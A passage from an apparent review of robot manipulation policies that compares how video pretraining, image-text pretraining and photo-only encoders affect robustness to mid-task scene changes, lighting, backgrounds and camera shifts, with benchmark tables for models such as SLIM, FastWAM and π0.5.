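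More video can also help with tasks missing from the policy's training data. *ZimaBlue* (2026) tested its policy on such tasks in the real world. Success was 36.1% with 300 hours of data from the test robot and 46.1% after adding data from other robots. Adding 60,000 hours of video, much of it first-person, raised success to 66.9%, and 120,000 hours raised it to 77.8%. This is good evidence that video without action labels is useful, but without scores on familiar tasks, we can't tell whether the policy became more robust or just more skilled overall.

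### When the scene changes during a task

A policy that predicts the future might be better at noticing when something unexpected happens. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 policies on scenes that change partway through a task. It ran each of 8,000 cases twice. One run had no added change. The other repeated the same actions until the robot's hand approached an object, then introduced one lasting change, such as moving the target or the camera.

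Every policy lost between 11.0 and 25.7 points. The table gives the average loss for each family of policies. VLA-JEPA is a VLA that also learned to predict features of future video.

| Change | Eight VLAs | VLA-JEPA | Five world-action models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or sensor noise | 26.6 | 30.3 | 29.1 |
| Target or destination moved | 34.0 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| Appearance or clutter | 4.6 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
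| Obstacle in the path | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| All changes | 17.5 | 19.2 | 18.9 |

VLAs and world-action models perform almost the same on average, even when the target moves, where predicting motion should help most. Three VLAs had the highest success rates after a change (MolmoAct2, π0.5 and DM0.5, at 62% to 67%), followed by two world-action models, Cosmos Policy and HiMem-WAM. These policies also differ in size and training data, so the averages don't isolate the effect of video pretraining.

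Differences within a family are much larger. When sensor noise began mid-task, FastWAM's success rate fell from 43.4% to 0.3%. Moving the camera had little effect on HiMem-WAM, also a world-action model. It succeeded in 72.5% of the camera cases without the change, 68.8% when the camera moved before the task began and 72.6% when it moved partway through. For π0.5, the figures were 79.5%, 51.3% and 55.3%. HiMem-WAM's type of pretraining can't fully explain why it tolerates these camera changes well, since FastWAM doesn't.

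Slow reactions aren't the whole problem either. Letting four of the policies take new pictures more often or less often never closed the gap.

### Robustness without captions

Yu and colleagues also trained policies on actions alone with two other backbones, the VLM Qwen3.5 and the photo-only encoder DINOv2, with a separate text model to read the instruction for DINOv2. The table also includes StarVLA-α, the web-pretrained VLA compared with MINERVA earlier, and SLIM, a policy with only 0.47 billion parameters from *SLIM-0.5B* (2026).

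| | Images learned from | Light | Background | Camera | Starting state | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 policy | Images with text | 92.6 | 54.8 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 93.0 | 75.5 |
| StarVLA-α | Images with text | 95.8 | 94.6 | 48.7 | 63.4 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| DINOv2 policy | Photos only | 87.0 | 85.5 | 37.9 | 33.0 | 78.3 | 72.7 |
| SLIM | Photos only | 94.8 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 36.9 | 86.1 | 83.2 |

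SLIM's image encoder also starts from DINOv2, and it encodes instructions with T5-small, a pretrained text model. It has no pretraining on robot data. Before learning to act, it trains on the LIBERO demonstrations to predict the actions that connect two moments and the image features that follow from given actions. Its success rate is 97.5% without perturbations and 77.5% on LIBERO-Plus, and it runs about three times as fast as π0.5.

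Neither photo-only policy learned to connect images with text before training on robot tasks, yet both score about 80 points higher than MINERVA under new lighting and new backgrounds. SLIM comes within three points of StarVLA-α in both conditions. As with the VLAs, colour augmentation could account for part of this. But on a real arm with new backgrounds, SLIM scored 49 out of 100 for progress, close to π0.5's 54, while FastWAM scored 2.

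Both policies pretrained only on photos do poorly from new starting positions. A lack of captions probably doesn't explain this, because MINERVA does much better from those positions without any pretraining. SLIM does poorly even though it receives the arm's state as an input, so that information evidently isn't enough.

These results weaken the case for image-text pretraining, but not for pretraining in general. Every policy here that copes with new lighting started with image or video features learned from large datasets. Fang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about CLIP. Even tolerance for reworded instructions doesn't seem to require training on images and text together. The DINOv2 policy and SLIM use language features from models trained only on text, and they score 86.5% and 87.6% with reworded instructions, both slightly above π0.5.
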